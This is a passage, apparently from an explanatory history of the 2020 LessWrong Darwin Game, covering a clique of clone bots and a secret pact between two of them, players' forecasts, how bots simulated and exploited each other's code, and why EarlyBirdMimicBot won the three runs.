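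The arrangement brought Multicore fewer points than it could have. A commenter on the final instalment of *The Darwin Game* asked why the helpers had not played 0, which would have let Multicore take 5 a turn. Multicore replied that EarlyBirdMimicBot, to save time, considered only 2 and 3 when it simulated an opponent, and that he had not thought to write a special rule for the helpers. Multicore also made a mistake with PasswordBot. It was meant to copy the last move of any stranger, which would have kept it alive longer, but the uploaded version attacked all strangers.

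Two of the loyal clones also had a secret agreement with each other. *The Mutant Game*, an account of a run with a faulty game engine, describes how lsusr found it. lsusr glanced at the payload of A Very Social Bot, a clone whose growth had changed around round 75, and noticed the comment "Neo: I know Kung Fu." The payload of another clone, a_comatose_squirrel, contained the reply from the same scene of *The Matrix*, "Morpheus: Show me." Each payload searched the opponent's code for the other clone's line.

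After the truce, the pair would have kept cooperating with each other while becoming steadily greedier towards the remaining clones. In round 150, a_comatose_squirrel would have played 0 and A Very Social Bot 5 whenever they met, giving A Very Social Bot all the points. The pact never took effect in that run, and it probably doesn't explain the change lsusr noticed, which came before the payloads were due to start. Vanilla_cabs knew about it and kept quiet at lsusr's request.

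### What the players expected

Several players posted forecasts after entries closed. philh's covered the clique in most detail, and Multicore's appeared with the announcement of the betrayal.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome in the official run |
|---|---|---|
| philh: some CloneBot passes the check but misbehaves | 5% | Yes |
| philh: some member submits nothing | 60% | Yes |
| philh: some member submits a program that isn't a CloneBot | 60% | Depends on whether EarlyBirdMimicBot counts as a CloneBot |
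| philh: a CloneBot wins | 75% | Depends on the same thing |
| philh: philh wins | 20% | No |
| Multicore: EarlyBirdMimicBot crashes or fails the check | 30% | No |
| Multicore: someone else enters a better MimicBot | 10% | No |
| Multicore: EarlyBirdMimicBot wins | 50% | Yes |

philh had said that a misbehaving clone would still count as a CloneBot. On that definition a CloneBot won and nobody submitted anything else; on the opposite one both answers are reversed. Either way philh was on the wrong side of 50% twice, and one of the two was the 5%, which philh called embarrassing. Another player had put the chance of a betrayal, deliberate or accidental, at 70%.

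philh's 5% is odd, because philh had tried to cheat the check. At least three of the ten members looked for a way to do so, and philh knew of one from the start. The figure makes sense only if philh thought the repaired check was too good to cheat, and philh's own failure to break it was weak evidence for that. Multicore did better, but wasn't certain of the outcome, and lowered the 50% after Taleuntum simulated a small tournament of eight programs in which EarlyBirdMimicBot finished roughly level with two of the clones.

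EarlyBirdMimicBot won the official run outright, and the clones died out before round 90. Their truce never expired and none of their payloads ran, which disappointed philh. One commenter thought Measure had a right to feel a little smug. Vanilla_cabs congratulated Multicore and thought the clique had probably been instrumental in the victory.

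## Simulating opponents, and how the three 2020 runs ended

The clique used its opponents' source code only to recognise clones, whereas a simulator runs the code to predict what the opponent will play. Players expected simulators to matter a lot in 2020, and spent much of the week before the deadline planning how to build, help or crash them.

### What a simulator could gain

In the class game, a program had to attack its opponent to find out whether it would fold, and lost points on every turn the opponent held out. A simulator could run a copy of the opponent against a hundred 3s before the first real turn. It could also identify a program that always played 0, or coordinate immediately with one that alternated between 2 and 3 on a fixed schedule.

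Simulation works only if the opponent is predictable. When a program chooses between 2 and 3 at random, its simulated copy may choose differently. Multicore thought only bad programs could be simulated, because a good one would use randomness to avoid repeating the same clash for a whole pairing.

An opponent's memory also makes it harder to simulate, as philh explained in a comment on *The Darwin Game*. If a simulator starts a new copy of the opponent every turn and gives it only the last move, the copy has no record of the earlier turns and may choose the wrong move. If the simulator keeps one copy running, it can get only one prediction a turn, because every extra call changes the copy's memory. The accurate method is to start a new copy each turn and replay the pairing so far, but this takes 5,050 simulated moves over 100 turns.

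Programs had little time to simulate their opponents. lsusr promised only not to disqualify programs that could make 100 moves in 0.05 seconds on lsusr's laptop. Replaying an opponent that used the full 0.05 seconds would take about 2.5 seconds, fifty times the limit. One player had hoped for about five seconds a move, but lsusr calculated that ten programs that slow would need more than four years to play 50 rounds. Taleuntum had planned to test several strategies against each opponent for at least 100 simulated turns, but dropped the plan after seeing the limit.

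Looking only a few turns ahead takes less computation but can give the wrong answer. A player posted a BullyBot that played 3 until its opponent had also played 3 four times, and then cooperated. Holding out against it loses 8 points compared with folding, then gains half a point a turn, so it comes out ahead only after more than 20 turns. To look 21 turns ahead, a simulator would have to check about two million sequences of 2s and 3s. With a shorter horizon, it would fold for the whole pairing and score 200 points instead of 240.

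Two simulators can also get stuck running each other, since each copy starts a copy of the other program. Duclaux and colleagues give this endless recursion as their reason for focusing on programs that search for proofs. If each program has a small probability of making a move without simulating, the chain eventually stops. Glass (2026) writes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that later theorists identified this kind of simulation, rather than proof, as the robust route to program equilibrium. In 2020 a simulator could also break the loop by giving the simulated opponent a false version of the function that fetched source code.

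### Hostile code

A program that runs its opponent's code also runs any harmful code the opponent's author has put there. When one player asked who would be to blame if such code crashed a simulator, lsusr answered "simulate at your own risk". The crashed program would be disqualified, and the tournament would restart without it. A program could attack a simulator from inside the simulation, but it could not otherwise interfere with its opponents or the game engine. lsusr first ran every entry against a few simple programs to remove any that had endless loops of their own before they could hang other programs.

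Under these rules, the threat of a crash was enough to deter people from simulating opponents, so Taleuntum's lie about crashing simulators worked. lsusr later wrote that the tournament had no simulator killers. philh replied that incomprehensibot, philh's clone, was meant to be one, but only after the truce. It had no opportunity to do so in any of the three runs.

The best-known simulator was AbstractSpyTreeBot. Zack_M_Davis wrote it as a small programming exercise and posted the code within a day of lsusr's announcement. It started a new copy of its opponent every turn, so it had the memory problem that philh described, and Zack_M_Davis thought it would probably count as a FoldBot. It still did well against most of the silly bots.

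Because AbstractSpyTreeBot's code was public, it was also an easy target. Measure, who had argued against the clique, wrote MeasureBot to take control of it. When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran MeasureBot's code, the code found the program running it and replaced the part that chose that program's moves with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot then played 5 every turn and won the pairing 500 to 0. Nothing crashed, so lsusr had no reason to disqualify either program.

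The trick raised MeasureBot's early average score by only about 2%. In a pool of 54 programs, MeasureBot met AbstractSpyTreeBot in about 2% of its early pairings, so an extra 250 points in each added about 5 points to its average. Players discussing the early rounds of *The Darwin Game* thought that MeasureBot gained more from how it handled the silly bots. If an opponent played the same number below 3 three times in a row, MeasureBot took the rest of the 5 points from then on. It also gave in to steady attackers until round 10. The players were probably right, because MeasureBot still led for the first 20 rounds in the run that lacked AbstractSpyTreeBot.

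EarlyBirdMimicBot avoided the trap by simulating almost no opponents. It ran an opponent's code only if the code contained no more than two opening brackets, the number needed to define the two functions every entry required. Code that passed this test had no brackets left to call a function, whether to generate random numbers or to do damage. After lsusr published all the code, Multicore found that the only programs that passed were the PasswordBots, the helpers Multicore had arranged. OscillatingTwoThreeBot, which only alternated 2 and 3, failed because of an unnecessary pair of brackets.

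The programming language was a larger problem than the strict test. lsusr wrote the silly bots and the non-programmers' entries in Hy, and according to *The Mutant Game*, EarlyBirdMimicBot and AbstractSpyTreeBot could simulate only Python. Even with a looser test, they could not have simulated many of the simplest opponents. Multicore concluded that EarlyBirdMimicBot hadn't needed simulation anyway.

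Mowshowitz had designed a simulator, but lsusr declined to code it, so he instead entered BendBot, which he made easy for others to simulate. It used no random numbers, and until its move differed from its opponent's, it followed a fixed, irregular sequence of 2s and 3s that no one else was likely to have chosen. He reasoned that simulators would read the sequence and cooperate with BendBot from the first turn, while two simulators would lose a few points getting started with each other. He was sad to learn that some players considered a third bracket too dangerous. Even without that fear, the two simulators couldn't have run BendBot, because lsusr had coded it and wrote only in Hy. BendBot did well as an ordinary cooperator.

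LessWrong had held two earlier tournaments of this kind, both using the prisoner's dilemma. In 2013, 21 programs written in Scheme played each other once and could read each other's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three ignored the code and played at random. Three identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28, so a single run was too noisy to show that analysing the code had failed, though Glass treats it as proof. A reader ran the tournament 100 more times. The highest average went to a program that usually waited nine seconds before defecting, to make simulators run out of time, and a simulator came second. The 2014 tournament, in Haskell, let programs run their opponents safely but not read their code. The same three simulators tied for first place in 963 of its 1,000 runs. philh, who wrote one of them, thought that tit for tat would have done about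 as well.

A recent experiment with language models also ended in simple reciprocity. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), pairs of models wrote programs that played a ten-turn prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. Each model wrote ten programs, one per game, and from the second game on it saw the opponent's previous program before writing its own. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game. That use then fell sharply, and the models settled on variants of tit for tat. The models still read code between games, since only about a tenth of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's last one, and they no longer needed their programs to read it during play. In 2020, players could study an opponent in advance only if its author had published the code, as Zack_M_Davis had.

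### Three runs of the same entries

lsusr ran the tournament three times, because the first two runs contained mistakes.

| Run | Fault | Leaders | Fate of the clones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Programs received their own last move as if it were the opponent's, and the round number stayed at 0 | EarlyBirdMimicBot and the clones | Outlived every outsider by round 46 | CliqueZviBot, Taleuntum's clone, won |
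| Second | lsusr left out AbstractSpyTreeBot | MeasureBot until about round 20, then EarlyBirdMimicBot | All eight died between rounds 42 and 60 | EarlyBirdMimicBot, BendBot, MeasureBot and LiamGoddard remained at round 500 |
| Official | None reported | MeasureBot until about round 20, then EarlyBirdMimicBot | All died before round 90 | EarlyBirdMimicBot won, with Insub's CooperateBot second and BendBot third |

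The faults in the first run badly hurt ordinary cooperators. A program that meant to copy its opponent copied itself instead, so it repeated its opening 2 or 3 for the whole pairing. The clones recognised each other from their code before the first turn, so they still shared all 500 points, but they now split them 300 to 200. Which clone got the 300 depended partly on the round number, which never changed, so the same clone won every time a given pair met. By round 30, the clones and EarlyBirdMimicBot held all but 25 of about 5,400 copies.

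lsusr was puzzled that EarlyBirdMimicBot was only slightly ahead at that point in *The Mutant Game*, and suspected that its inability to simulate programs written in Hy was partly to blame. There is a simpler explanation. A MimicBot gains on loyal members when they fight outsiders, but with the round number stuck at 0 the clones never became more hostile, and the outsiders were soon almost gone. From then on, EarlyBirdMimicBot was in effect one more clone, winning some pairings 300 to 200 and losing others. *The Mutant Game* records the last outsider's death in round 46. EarlyBirdMimicBot died in round 243, and CliqueZviBot's last rival followed two rounds later. The truce never ended, so no payload had run.

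### Why EarlyBirdMimicBot won

With a working round number, the clones became steadily more hostile to outsiders from round 10. They never reached critical mass, so the hostility hurt them as well. In the second run they all died within about twenty rounds of each other, as their hostility neared its maximum.

EarlyBirdMimicBot was one of the few programs that did not suffer. A commenter on *The Darwin Game* pointed out that it and the clones cooperated and helped each other equally, so it was not exploiting them. But the clones and the outsiders were depriving each other of points, while EarlyBirdMimicBot collected close to the full 2.5 a turn from both. If it, the clones and a group of DefenseBots each held a third of the pool, and the clones always attacked the DefenseBots, EarlyBirdMimicBot would average 2.5 points a turn and the other two groups 1.67. Its share would rise to 43% in a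 single round. The real fight was milder because the clones' hostility grew gradually and some outsiders gave in.

It had also started well, and Multicore thought a good part of its early advantage came from folding to persistent attackers. In the early rounds of the second run, a silly bot that always played 2 did better than almost any other bot.

Once the fighting was over, the survivors all cooperated, and the free points that lsusr gave to pairs of copies favoured the program with the largest share. Suppose two programs remain, and each scores 250 points against its own copies and 247 against the other. A program with 60% of the pool averages

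$$0.6 \times 250 + 0.4 \times 247 = 248.8$$

and the other averages

$$0.4 \times 250 + 0.6 \times 247 = 248.2$$

The figure of 247 comes from Mowshowitz's comment on the middle rounds of the second run in *The Darwin Game*. In about half the rounds, BendBot and a similar program both opened with 2 and then 3, so each scored 2 points over those two turns instead of 5.

In one round, the larger program's share would grow only from 60% to about 60.06%. The growth would speed up as the gap widened, but the smaller program would still take roughly 800 rounds to fall to two copies, when lsusr's engine would remove it. The official run was also slow. EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40, but lsusr's account in *The Darwin Game* continues to round 1208.

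The runner-up, Insub's CooperateBot, did not read code. It opened with 2. If the last two moves added up to 5, it copied its opponent's move. Otherwise, it tossed a coin to choose between the larger of the two moves and 5 minus that number. Insub wanted the simplest rule that would start alternating quickly with other cooperators.

### Chance, and the reruns that players wanted

lsusr ran each version only once, and luck clearly affected the results. The clones give a rough idea of how much. They all behaved the same way before round 90, yet in the second run one died in round 42 and another in round 60. A few outsiders analysed their opponents' code and might have treated the clones differently, but two simpler programs fared just as unequally. lsusr's summaries describe both as tit for tat opening with 2, and one died in round 22 and the other in round 40.

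EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead in all three runs, so its success is the firmest result. The order behind it is much less certain. Insub's CooperateBot died in round 254 of the second run but came second in the official one. MeasureBot was among the last four in the second run but died in round 436 of the official one, even though it now had AbstractSpyTreeBot to exploit. Multicore had expected MeasureBot to do better with AbstractSpyTreeBot present. AbstractSpyTreeBot may have helped MeasureBot's rivals indirectly, or the difference may have been chance, and one run of each version is not enough to tell which.

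Even many repetitions would show only how these programs do against each other. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a prisoner's dilemma contest from its surviving code and added new strategies. They found that the original field especially favoured tit for tat, which was hard to displace from first place as long as most of the entries were the original ones.

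Players suggested many variations on the 2020 tournament. Mowshowitz wanted to run it several times, remove the silly bots and PasswordBots, end the free points for copies, and find the simplest program that could have won. Multicore wondered who would have won without EarlyBirdMimicBot, and what would have happened if the clones had reached round 90. Both asked about pairings of 101 turns. Because 101 is odd, whichever program opened with 3 would beat its partner 253 to 252, so BendBot would have been at a disadvantage when it opened with 2. lsusr published the code for the game and all the programs, but nobody appears to have published the results of a rerun.
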